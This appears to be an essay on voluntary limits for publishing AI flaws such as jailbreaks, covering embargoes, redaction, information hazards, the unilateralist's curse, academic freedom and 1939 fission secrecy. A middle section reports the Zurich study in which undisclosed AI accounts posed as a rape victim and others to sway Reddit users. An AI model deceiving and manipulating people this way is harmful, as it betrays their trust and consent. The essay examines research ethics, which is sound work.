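# Self-imposed ethical limits on publishing AI vulnerabilities and hazardous findings

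## What it means to limit publication without law

A researcher who finds a serious flaw in an AI model has to decide how much of it to publish. If the flaw is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse, the researcher can publish everything, including the exact wording of the input, report that the flaw exists but withhold the wording, or tell nobody. Often no law settles the choice, so any restraint has to come from the researcher or from an institution involved in the work, such as a university, a journal, a conference, or the company that built the model. A self-imposed limit is a restriction on publishing that researchers or their institutions adopt without a law requiring it.

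Physicists, cryptographers, virologists and software-security researchers all tried such limits before AI researchers, who have mostly borrowed from them. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an early survey of how people might misuse AI, recommended that the field look to computer security for models. The measures it suggested exploring included responsible disclosure of flaws, risk assessment before publication, and central licensing of access to powerful systems.

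### From delay to not doing the research

The mildest limit is delay. Under an embargo, only people who can act on a finding receive it until a fixed period ends, and then it is released to everyone else. Software researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker first and publish after a fix or an agreed period.

Redaction permanently leaves out some of the content, and how much protection it gives depends on what remains. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, ranks what a researcher might release in eight grades: a bare idea, a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. The less a researcher releases, the more skill someone needs to copy the work. This protection weakens over time because easy tools and how-to guides keep reducing the skill a given misuse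 takes.

Managed access shares sensitive material only with vetted applicants, and it combines easily with redaction. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well AI models resist jailbreaks, recommends publishing aggregate results and limiting the detailed evidence to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. Publishing the evidence could enable misuse. Developers could also train their models on the test inputs, and a good score would then be little evidence that a model resists jailbreaks.

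Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a ladder of four options: public release, public release with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Under delayed release, the researcher announces at once that a restriction exists and why, then releases the material when the risk has fallen or a defence exists. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not the recipe for the drug. The ladder rightly excludes complete silence, since nobody can contest a restriction they don't know about.

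The most drastic limit is not to do the research. Hagendorff thinks this makes sense only for narrow applied projects, since most machine-learning methods serve many purposes. The standard objection is that somebody else will do the work anyway. He answers that restraint spreads by example, and that somebody else only *might* do the work. The second answer is correct but weak for jailbreaks, where the probability may be close to one. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, point out that security researchers also have to consider the harm of forgoing a study, not just the harm of doing it.

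### What makes a true finding dangerous

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) supplied the usual term for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Such hazards include data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can exist without that level of detail. For example, the idea that fission could power a bomb may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent possibility that was already public, which saves an adversary from having to search for it.

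Redacting a jailbreak removes the data (its exact wording) but may leave the idea (the general trick) visible. Trying to suppress the idea as well can backfire, since an adversary who notices the attempt learns that the secret is worth having. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

Dual-use research is research whose results can readily serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The older sense of the term contrasted civilian with military uses, but civilian uses can also be harmful, as in phishing. The label is nearly useless for deciding what to withhold in security work. Lent and colleagues tried an existing checklist that asks whether a piece of language research could serve military purposes, harm marginalised groups or help someone manipulate people. For research on attacking language models, the answer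 to each question is typically yes. The label can prompt a researcher to stop and think, but the decision has to depend on how much publication would add to both beneficial and harmful uses.

### Reasons to publish and reasons to withhold

Publication lets other people check a finding, which is especially important in AI safety because checking is rare there. In a pilot sample of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though he coded the papers himself, so the result is only indicative. Publication also helps defenders, who can test their own systems faster with working code than with a vague description. It puts pressure on the maker, who can put off a private complaint more easily than a public one. It also warns users. Lent and colleagues discuss a hypothetical medical implant that has a security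 flaw and a bankrupt manufacturer. Nobody is left to notify or to issue a fix, but the patients arguably have a right to know about the flaw.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) adds that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on, a benefit that has little to do with any particular flaw. Outsiders cannot hold laboratories to account without this knowledge.

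The main reason to withhold a finding is that others could misuse it, and they can do so quickly. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers used more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. The case for waiting is strongest when a fix is on the way, since otherwise there is no clear point at which to publish. Hagendorff argues that some harmful uses of machine learning may never have a "patch", and concludes that in certain areas researchers should not publish, or not do the work at all. Security researchers mostly resist that conclusion because, in their experience, secrecy is hard to maintain and gives the people relying on it a false sense of safety.

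Practice in AI has not caught up with either side of this argument. Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacking and defending language models, published from 2019 to 2024. Forty-one had no discussion of ethics, and none reported notifying a model's maker before publication. In some cases there was nobody obvious to notify, because the researchers had attacked models they trained themselves. But the papers on attacks against newer commercial models did not mention disclosure either. The researchers may have notified the makers without saying so, but that would be a strange omission if the field expected disclosure.

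### Conscience, professional rules and law

Restraint can come from a researcher's own conscience, but it then binds only that researcher and lasts only until they change their mind. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell no one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that after war broke out, Rotblat feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues.

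The rules of a profession or institution bind more people than a researcher's personal limits do. These rules include codes of conduct, journal policies, university review and a company's own checks before release. On the professional account of academic freedom, scholars answer to their peers under the standards of their field, so a limit that peers set is a different kind of limit from one that a government imposes.

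Law is the third source. Governments classify information and punish those who disclose it. Export controls can require a licence before someone sends technical material abroad, and a court can order a particular person not to publish. Hagendorff writes that compulsion can stifle innovation, push research into secrecy and create black markets. He also doubts that it works well on digital goods, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Voluntary rules, by contrast, fail because organisations ignore them or sign them to fend off criticism.

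A non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a person to reveal information, falls between institutional rules and law. Signing is voluntary and no legislature writes the terms, but once a researcher has signed, the other party can sue over a breach. A researcher who keeps quiet under an NDA may be following their ethics or avoiding a lawsuit, so it is hard to tell from such cases whether limits can hold without law. Some AI companies attach NDAs to bug bounties, the programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Terms of service raise a similar problem. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), the terms of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some AI researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings.

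### Penalties that need no court

A rule is only advice unless someone enforces it. The institutions of research can penalize violations, mostly by withholding something the researcher wants.

Journals can reject a paper, or accept it on condition that the authors cut or delay part of it. Conferences can also reject a paper and bar its authors from submitting again. Rejection should matter to researchers because, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) explains, a rejected paper probably gets little attention, while an accepted one gains a seal of approval. Funders can require an ethics assessment with each application and refuse or stop the grant. Employers can withhold permission to publish, and can discipline or dismiss someone who publishes anyway. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) notes that Google has said it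 reviews its research for potential abuse before sharing it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that a company board could do such reviews or commission them from outside.

A company that runs a model on its own servers has an unusually direct penalty, because it can close a researcher's account and stop the work that day. Peers have the slowest penalty, which is loss of reputation. They can decline to collaborate with, invite or recommend a colleague.

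Researchers can bypass journals by posting papers on a preprint server, which does not require full peer review. Hagendorff cites two researchers who asked mathematicians about publishing a method for breaking encryption. The typical reply was that they would post it immediately, as was their right. Rejection by a journal therefore matters less in machine learning, where preprints are routine, than in a field where researchers reach readers mainly through journals. Editors also lack a clear mandate. In a survey that Hagendorff cites, most researchers disagreed that editors should reject papers because reviewers worried about the social acceptability of the findings. Science also rewards publication. A researcher who complies with a limit gives up credit and perhaps priority, and Hagendorff notes that somebody would have to find a way to make up for that loss.

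### The unilateralist's curse

Penalties matter for well-meaning people as well as reckless or selfish ones, because of a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several researchers have the same dangerous finding, all want what is best for everyone, and each decides alone whether to publish. Their estimates of the harm will differ, and the finding comes out as soon as the most optimistic of them decides to publish. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody's estimate is badly wrong.

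The arithmetic is short. Suppose the finding should stay private, and each of n researchers independently has probability p of wrongly deciding to publish. Each one holds back with probability 1 - p, so all of them hold back with probability (1 - p)^n. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^n.

If each researcher independently has a 5% chance of wrongly publishing a hazardous finding, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 23% among five researchers and about 64% among twenty, even though researchers in the larger group are no less careful.

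Independence is doing a lot of work here. Real researchers read the same papers, talk to each other and share assumptions. If they all reached the same verdict every time, the group would behave like one person and the risk would stay at 5% whatever its size. In between, suppose that half the time everyone follows a shared judgement and half the time they judge separately:

| Researchers | Independent judgements | Shared half the time | Always shared |
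|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 35% | 5% |

Correlated errors make the unilateralist's curse less severe, but they also make polling colleagues less useful, because colleagues who share a researcher's blind spots add confidence without adding much information. If five researchers each have a 5% chance of wrongly favoring publication and their errors are independent, a majority vote reduces the chance of wrongly publishing to about 0.1%. If their errors are identical, the chance remains 5%.

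Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They can pool their evidence, vote, or follow an existing institution, such as a group of journals that agreed to screen papers for information prone to misuse, under procedures that had no legal force. A researcher who cannot consult anyone can still require a higher estimated value before publishing. In one worked case, the true value of publication and each person's error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The only researcher able to publish should then do so on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two researchers and to 1 for each of four. The forum essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues, against looser uses of the idea, that the unilateralist's curse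 affects people who take their own estimate at face value.

Deferring to the group can also fail, and the same formula describes how often. If each of five reviewers can veto a paper that ought to appear, and each wrongly objects 5% of the time, the paper has a 23% chance of never appearing. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this reverse case, in which any one person can spoil a good initiative.

Voting avoids the veto problem but leaves open who should vote. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials with access to them would presumably have voted against him, and the people with the most to gain from the leak had no access. Widening the vote is difficult because, as Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) observe in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, outsiders cannot judge a dangerous finding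 without learning it, at which point the vote is moot. They also concede that conformity could strengthen groups that are already powerful. If everyone who knows of a flaw works for the company it would embarrass, deferring to the group means deferring to the company.

The historical record doesn't obviously favour conformity. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* acknowledges that much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped, and a forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this point against it. The paper argues that older societies deferred too much to authority, so the curse may have been a useful counterweight, whereas modern science rewards originality and priority. That is plausible for an academic racing to publish first, but much less so for an employee under an NDA, who already has strong reasons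 to stay quiet. Whether a rule of deference helps depends on whether people are already under pressure to publish or to stay quiet, and both pressures exist in AI.

Navaie proposes making each decision to withhold open to challenge. A small committee that includes an independent reviewer would record who could misuse the material and how, how much harm could follow, what milder measures might work, which level of disclosure applies and when to review the decision. Its members would sign a public log entry, and anyone could appeal to a second committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the original decision. So far this is only a proposal. Navaie has tested the accompanying scoring scheme on eight published papers but has not tested the appeal process.

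## Academic freedom as a profession's right to set its own rules

In the standard American account of academic freedom, professors claimed freedom for their profession as a whole and promised in return that the profession would discipline its own members. This is narrower than a freedom for scholars to publish whatever they find, which is what many people, professors included, take academic freedom to mean. A committee that decides what a colleague may publish, like the one Navaie proposes, seems to breach academic freedom in that broader sense. Whether a rule against publishing hazardous results is compatible with the narrower account depends on what professional ethics covers and who decides that someone has violated it.

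### The bargain of 1915

In the early twentieth century, boards of trustees controlled most American universities, and many trustees had business interests to protect. Some trustees dismissed professors whose opinions they disliked. In 1915 the new American Association of University Professors (AAUP) appointed a committee of fifteen professors to consider the problem, and its chairman received eleven complaints within the year. The committee's report, the *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure*, became the founding text of academic freedom in the United States.

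The committee started from the premise that universities exist to advance knowledge, teach students and train experts for public service. A university can do none of this well if people suspect that donors or politicians dictate its professors' conclusions. Trustees therefore hold the university in trust for the public. They appoint professors but may not dictate their conclusions, just as a president has no say over federal judges' rulings after appointing them. Somebody still has to deal with incompetent or dishonest professors, and the committee thought that only other scholars could do it, because outsiders lacked the competence and people would always suspect their motives.

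This freedom depended on scholars reaching their conclusions through "competent and patient and sincere inquiry". Any necessary restraints on what they said should mainly be "self-imposed, or enforced by the public opinion of the profession", with formal discipline for the occasional bad case. The committee claimed absolute freedom for the academic profession, but expressly not for whatever an individual scholar might say. It also warned that if professors would not discipline their colleagues, less qualified people would do it. The bioethicist David Resnik later made a similar case for self-regulation in biology.

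Both sides of the modern argument can quote the committee's document, although the committee hardly considered dangerous results. It concentrated on teaching and public speech because it thought freedom of research was already safe almost everywhere. Where it did mention research, it called for "complete and unlimited freedom to pursue inquiry and publish its results".

Most universities use a shorter text, the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the AAUP negotiated with an association of colleges. It entitles teachers to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", provided they adequately perform their other academic duties, and it adds that academic freedom carries duties as well as rights. According to the AAUP's *FAQs on Academic Freedom*, more than 280 scholarly and educational associations have endorsed the 1940 text. About three-quarters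 of faculty handbooks and union agreements at four-year institutions with tenure draw on it.

The AAUP describes its policies as recommendations rather than laws. But the law professor Matthew Finkin points out in *Non-Disciplinary Professorial Speech* that a university's academic freedom policy can become part of the employment contract, which courts can then enforce. The profession's rules can therefore be both self-imposed and legally binding, somewhat like an NDA.

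### Why the right belongs to the profession

Finkin and another law professor, Robert Post, wrote the best-known modern defence of this account, *For the Common Good* (2009). Tanenhaus (2010) explains in a *Book Review* that they begin by asking why scholars should have freedoms that other members of the public lack. Individual rights can't justify special freedoms for scholars, since everybody has those rights. Finkin and Post answer that the public benefits from the knowledge scholars produce, and that producing it depends on professional standards, including peer review. Academic freedom is the freedom to practise the profession under those standards. Universities already act as though this were true when they hire and promote people by judging their research, which they couldn't do if every scholar were immune from judgement.

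In *An Authoritative Word on Academic Freedom*, the literary scholar Stanley Fish argues that the public supports the project of producing knowledge and would have no reason to keep supporting academic freedom if professors presented it as a personal privilege.

William Van Alstyne, also a legal scholar, gave a more individual definition, which the Crowe Foundation reproduces. He called academic freedom a "personal liberty" to investigate and publish on any subject of professional interest without risk to one's job or "threat of other sanction", except for an adequately demonstrated and "inexcusable breach of professional ethics". "Other sanction" is broad enough to include many non-legal sanctions. Van Alstyne also excluded any accountability to standards of economic benefit, acceptable interest or right thinking. Under his definition, an accuser has to show that publishing a paper was an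 inexcusable breach of professional ethics, not just that the paper will harm society.

Reichman (2025), in *The Foundations of Academic Freedom*, bases academic freedom on both professional autonomy and the public good, and acknowledges that the two are in tension. He says that letting scholars decide for themselves what is acceptable is rather elitist and undemocratic, but is justified because their work serves the public. This leaves more room for a rule about hazards than Van Alstyne's definition does, since a profession that claims a privilege because it serves the public can hardly disregard harm to the public. Reichman does not draw that conclusion himself. His examples of what academic freedom does not protect, publishing nonsense as research and teaching the Bible in a biology class, are both failures of scholarly quality.

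### How this differs from free speech

In the United States, the First Amendment protects speech from government interference. It does not require a journal to publish a paper or a private university to tolerate one. It also protects all opinions equally, whereas much of scholars' work is judging some ideas to be worse than others. The AAUP treats this difference as the main reason free speech is a poor model for academic freedom.

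Academic freedom as a professional right sometimes protects professors more than the courts do. Finkin describes a philosophy instructor at a public university who claimed online that racial differences in IQ were genetic. The university ended his appointment, and a court allowed it because the hostility to his post threatened to disrupt the institution. Under the AAUP's standard, a university can dismiss professors for what they say as citizens only if it clearly shows they are unfit for their jobs, so outrage alone would not be enough.

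A professor who finds a jailbreak could need free-speech law or academic freedom for protection. Free-speech law might stop a government from banning the paper, but it gives the professor no claim against a conference that rejects it. Academic freedom should protect the professor if the model's maker complains and an embarrassed university wants to discipline them. It gives much less protection against colleagues who have adopted a rule about jailbreaks and apply it fairly.

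### Hogan's case for personal ethics

Hogan (2015), in *The Personal Ethics of Academic Freedom*, argues that rules and institutions leave out personal ethics, the principles people use to make decisions apart from self-interest and enforceable rules, including professional ones. People apply these principles mainly to themselves. Hogan sets a low threshold for criticising one's own conduct, a higher one for condemning a colleague even privately, and a still higher one for doing so publicly. Formal punishment is a different kind of judgement, about fitness for the job. He calls the use of shame to punish others "moralism". On this view, colleagues who shun a researcher for publishing a jailbreak are not practising personal ethics, even if the researcher was wrong to publish.

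Hogan also trusts peers less than the AAUP's founders did. He cites studies in which reviewers accepted nearly identical papers when the conclusions fit the field's doctrine or their authors came from a prestigious university, and rejected them otherwise. He concludes that anyone who wants to restrict a piece of work should bear the burden of proof. The burden should be heavier when the author is an outsider or the view is unusual, and the objections should be specific enough for the author to rebut.

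Hogan wants reviewers to distrust their own urge to suppress findings. This is nearly the reverse of the advice Bostrom and colleagues give about the unilateralist's curse, which is that researchers should distrust their own judgement that a finding is safe to publish. Both pieces of advice are good for the people they address, but a researcher deciding whether to withhold their own finding could reasonably cite either.

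Hogan relaxes the burden of proof where a claim has practical risks. Someone who wants to hold back an article about a new drug might only need to show that the author hasn't sufficiently established the drug's benefits and risks. That concession doesn't carry over well to information hazards. Better evidence makes a drug paper safer to publish, but it may make a paper on a jailbreak more dangerous, because attackers prefer methods that work.

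### Whether a rule about hazards fits

Supporters of a hazard rule can point out that scholars already punish colleagues for conduct that has nothing to do with accuracy. The AAUP lists professional ethics separately from professional competence among the limits on academic freedom, and gives as its example following the regulations on research with human subjects. A study can be accurate and original and still breach those regulations. Some machine-learning conferences already review the ethics of papers as well as their quality.

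Human-subjects rules mainly concern what researchers do to people during a study, whereas a hazard rule concerns what strangers do afterwards. But research ethics already covers one harm of the second kind. A medical researcher who publishes patients' names next to their diagnoses has done something wrong, even though much of the harm would come from what employers, relatives or blackmailers did with the information, and few people would say academic freedom protects that. The analogy is imperfect because the patients took part in the study and expected confidentiality, while the people whom a jailbreak might endanger usually have no relationship with the researcher.

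The texts on academic freedom better support the case against letting a profession restrict the publication of hazardous findings. The 1940 Statement grants full freedom to publish and mentions no exception for dangerous results. Finkin reads it to mean that nobody may punish scholars for what they say in their own field if they have followed the profession's standards of care and ethics. Northern Illinois University's *Academic Freedom 101* makes freedom to publish "subject to the academic judgment of their peers", but predicting what criminals will do with a finding isn't obviously an academic judgement.

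The 1915 committee reserved judgement to scholars partly because they knew the subject, but that knowledge may not extend to misuse. A chemist can tell whether a synthesis works but may know very little about who would want to use it, and an AI researcher is in the same position with a jailbreak. Police officers and intelligence analysts may be better qualified than the author's department to judge the risk of misuse. The committee's other reason, that people would suspect outsiders' motives, holds up better. A company has an interest in keeping quiet about flaws in its own product, and a government may want to exploit them itself. The sensible arrangement is probably for peers to decide after taking advice from people who understand misuse.

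Old bans on ideas are a further reason for caution. Reichman recalls that in 1277 the Bishop of Paris banned 219 philosophical and theological concepts, in one of sixteen such lists at the university over two centuries. The people who drew up these lists presumably also thought they were preventing harm, and a rule that lets reviewers suppress "dangerous ideas" would be hard to distinguish from theirs. Asking a researcher to notify a model's maker and wait ninety days is much easier to defend, because the conclusion is still published and others can argue with it. The 1915 committee itself accepted restraint on the "matter or manner" of what scholars say, and delay or redaction mostly concerns manner.

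A hazard rule can fit the professional account only if the profession has adopted it as part of its ethics. The lack of reported disclosure that Lent and colleagues found suggests that the AI field had not adopted such a rule by 2024. A university that punished a researcher for doing what everyone else in the field was doing would be inventing the norm after the fact.

### What a fair hearing would need

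The AAUP insists that formal discipline follow a fair procedure. Its 1915 committee wanted specific written charges and a trial by a judicial committee, chosen by the faculty or its senate, before any dismissal or demotion. The 1940 Statement adds that the accused may bring an adviser and that there should be a full record. Under current AAUP standards, the administration must prove its case to an elected faculty committee, whether it seeks dismissal, suspension or another severe penalty.

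Suppose a faculty adopts a rule requiring researchers to notify a model's maker before publishing a working jailbreak, and a professor posts one without notifying anybody. A charge against the professor would have to identify the rule and the material that breached it. The professor could answer that the maker had ignored three earlier reports, or that the same wording had been circulating for months. The 1940 Statement calls for testimony from other scholars in cases of alleged incompetence. A charge about hazards would also need expert testimony, preferably from security specialists who don't work for the maker.

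The penalty would also have to be proportionate. The AAUP's *Freedom and Responsibility* (1970) encouraged faculties to develop sanctions short of dismissal, such as warnings and reprimands, for demonstrated violations of appropriate norms, provided that faculty judgement played a crucial part. A first failure to notify seems to call for a reprimand.

A full record of the hearing would contain the hazardous material, so the committee would have to keep that part of the file under managed access. Hearings are also slow, and an author can post a paper in minutes. The AAUP's procedures mainly protect a scholar's job and have no mechanism for holding back a paper before it appears. A university that wanted one could adapt the AAUP's rule that a professor may be suspended during proceedings only if their continued work threatens immediate harm. Any hold would also need a short deadline, or the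 university could suppress the paper by never finishing the review.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In 2025, a dispute at the University of Zurich tested whether a university would stop publication of a study that broke ethical rules. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds in real arguments, so they used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum had about 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*).

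From November 2024 to March 2025, AI accounts in the experiment posted 1,783 comments without disclosing that they were AI-generated. To personalise replies, the researchers used a second AI model to infer users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The Decoder reported that these personalised replies had the highest success rate, 18%. Some accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

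An ethics committee that had seen the project in advance called it exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not comply with the rules, and the committee could do little about this because its assessments were only recommendations. A university spokesperson said the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project and publishing the results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The forum's moderators also alleged that the researchers had moved to personalised replies without a further ethics review, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

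The researchers eventually told the moderators what they had done. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators disagreed and complained to the university, asking for a public apology, discipline for the researchers and no publication. BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment On Reddit* quotes their argument that allowing publication would encourage other researchers to experiment on communities without consent.

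Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but refused to block publication, saying that doing so was outside its purview. The university also told the moderators that the insights were important, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. These answers are slightly strange together, because if the university had no power over publication, it had no need to weigh the benefits. By weighing them, it suggested that it might have acted if the balance had been different.

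After more than a month of exchanges with the researchers, the moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April 2025. Other academics quickly condemned it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The profession's public opinion was working much as the AAUP's founders had imagined, except that they would have expected the critics to know who the researchers were. The university refused to name them, and they had left their names off the draft paper.

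Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced that the company would send formal legal demands to the university and the research team. By the next day the university was saying that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. It also promised a stricter review process and said its ethics committee would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

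It is hard to say what changed the researchers' minds. The private complaint had produced a warning but no limit on publication. Public condemnation and the legal threat then came within three days of each other, and the researchers withdrew the paper almost immediately. Reddit did not disclose what it demanded, as eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* noted, so outsiders can't tell whether the demands mentioned publication. A legal threat can also work without reaching a court. The case is therefore poor evidence that professional ethics can stop a paper without help from law.

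Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a clearer example. The psychologist Minna Lyons and her co-authors retracted a paper after complaints from the online community they had studied. The retraction notice attributed the decision to those complaints and to discussions with other researchers and people with lived experience. This suggests that criticism alone can sometimes lead to a retraction, at least when the authors are willing to listen.

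The Zurich researchers withheld formal publication, but they had already shared a draft of their findings. Although public access to the draft ended by 30 April, Retraction Watch had downloaded a copy and linked to it. The researchers still lost a publication, which served the moderators' purpose of deterrence. A remaining copy would matter much more for a hazardous finding such as a jailbreak, because withdrawing the paper would deny its author credit without protecting anyone.

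The main complaint was about consent, not about what readers might do with the results. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons (*The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, 2025) that study participants provide a service, so researchers must inform them even of low risks. The moderators similarly contrasted the Zurich study with one by OpenAI, which had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's data without experimenting on its users. They didn't argue that the Zurich results were themselves an information hazard, though someone could have, since the results might encourage propagandists.

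Research ethics has long required consent, so the moderators had an easier case to make than anyone objecting to publishing hazardous findings would have. The university still said it could not block the paper. A university that takes this view of its powers is unlikely to block an accurate paper produced without breaking any rules, however dangerous its contents.

### Researchers who work for companies

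Researchers at AI companies lack even these protections. The 1940 Statement covers teachers, and a note extends it to researchers without teaching duties only if they are attached to an academic institution. The AAUP considers it a threat to academic freedom when a company that funds university research can review the findings before publication, but such review is a normal condition of employment for a company's own researchers.

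The AAUP's founders used the term "proprietary" for institutions whose owners decide what their scholars may conclude. They asked only that such institutions not pretend to be places of free inquiry, not that they be abolished. A corporate laboratory is an awkward case because its owner controls what it publishes, but its scientists send papers to academic conferences, where readers may assume that the authors were free to report whatever they found.

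In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with colleagues inside and outside the company on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from their training data. Google was already using such models in its search engine. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of the Google employees. She asked who had reviewed it and what they had objected to, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said Google had fired her.

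Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, defended the decision on scholarly grounds. He said that the paper had ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had submitted it too late for proper review. Those criticisms may have been fair, but peer reviewers often make similar ones, and authors usually respond by adding references. Google had also chosen the reviewers, withheld their names and had a commercial interest in the technology under criticism, so outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting the quality of its research or its business. The same difficulty would arise if a company withheld a paper as an information hazard, because that explanation, even if true, would also be convenient for a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing flaw.

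Google's demand did not stop publication of the paper, which appeared at an academic conference in March 2021 with Gebru's name on it. One of her co-authors, the linguist Emily Bender, worked at the University of Washington, where Google had no power to make her withdraw it, and she kept her job.

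## Voluntary secrecy in nuclear physics and cryptography

Scientists who agree to withhold results cannot stop outsiders who have the same results from publishing them. A few physicists ran into this problem in 1939, when they tried and failed to keep research on nuclear fission private. American physicists tried again in 1940 and succeeded. Some forty years later, American cryptographers began sending their papers to an intelligence agency for review, under a voluntary scheme backed by the threat of legislation.

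### Szilard's appeal to his colleagues

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy. If it also releases enough new neutrons, these can split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which could power a reactor or perhaps a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard suggested in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the version he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money because he had patented the idea, though he had done so to control its use.

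The discovery of fission made the idea plausible, and in January 1939 Szilard approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, about keeping the research secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

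On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris. Szilard warned that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, said that physicists should perhaps not publish on the subject, and promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy. The French team now knew that they had a competitor and had no reason to think he would hold back. No cable came, and on 16 March they reported in the journal *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

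The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When the French note reached New York, he concluded there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

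Szilard and his friends proposed an embargo. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The plan could penalize laboratories that refused to cooperate without any legal force, because they would not see the others' manuscripts. Szilard argued that if the Americans kept quiet, Joliot-Curie would have to join them, since otherwise they could read his results and he could not read theirs.

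The plan quickly gained support. Two prominent British physicists backed it, and a group in Washington with related results promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr, visiting from Denmark, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he agreed to go along. The organisers also enlisted John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. On 31 March they cabled the proposal to Paris.

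### Why Joliot-Curie refused

Joliot-Curie discussed the cable at length with his collaborators. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. His team also thought bombs were a distant prospect and industrial power was much nearer. They needed money to develop industrial power, and they might not get it if they kept quiet and somebody else published first.

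The French found it hard to believe that everyone would comply with an unprecedented pact, especially since only two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group had written to them about it. One of the two, Szilard, had a three-month guest appointment at Columbia and was paying for his research with borrowed money, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department history. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

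In February, an American news service reported that the Washington group had detected neutrons from uranium, and it later wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of that work. The French therefore had reason to think that the secret was already out and that Americans were getting the credit. Szilard cabled that the Washington neutrons came from a harmless side effect and that the group had promised to withhold further papers. Joliot-Curie's final answer was "question studied my opinion is to publish now".

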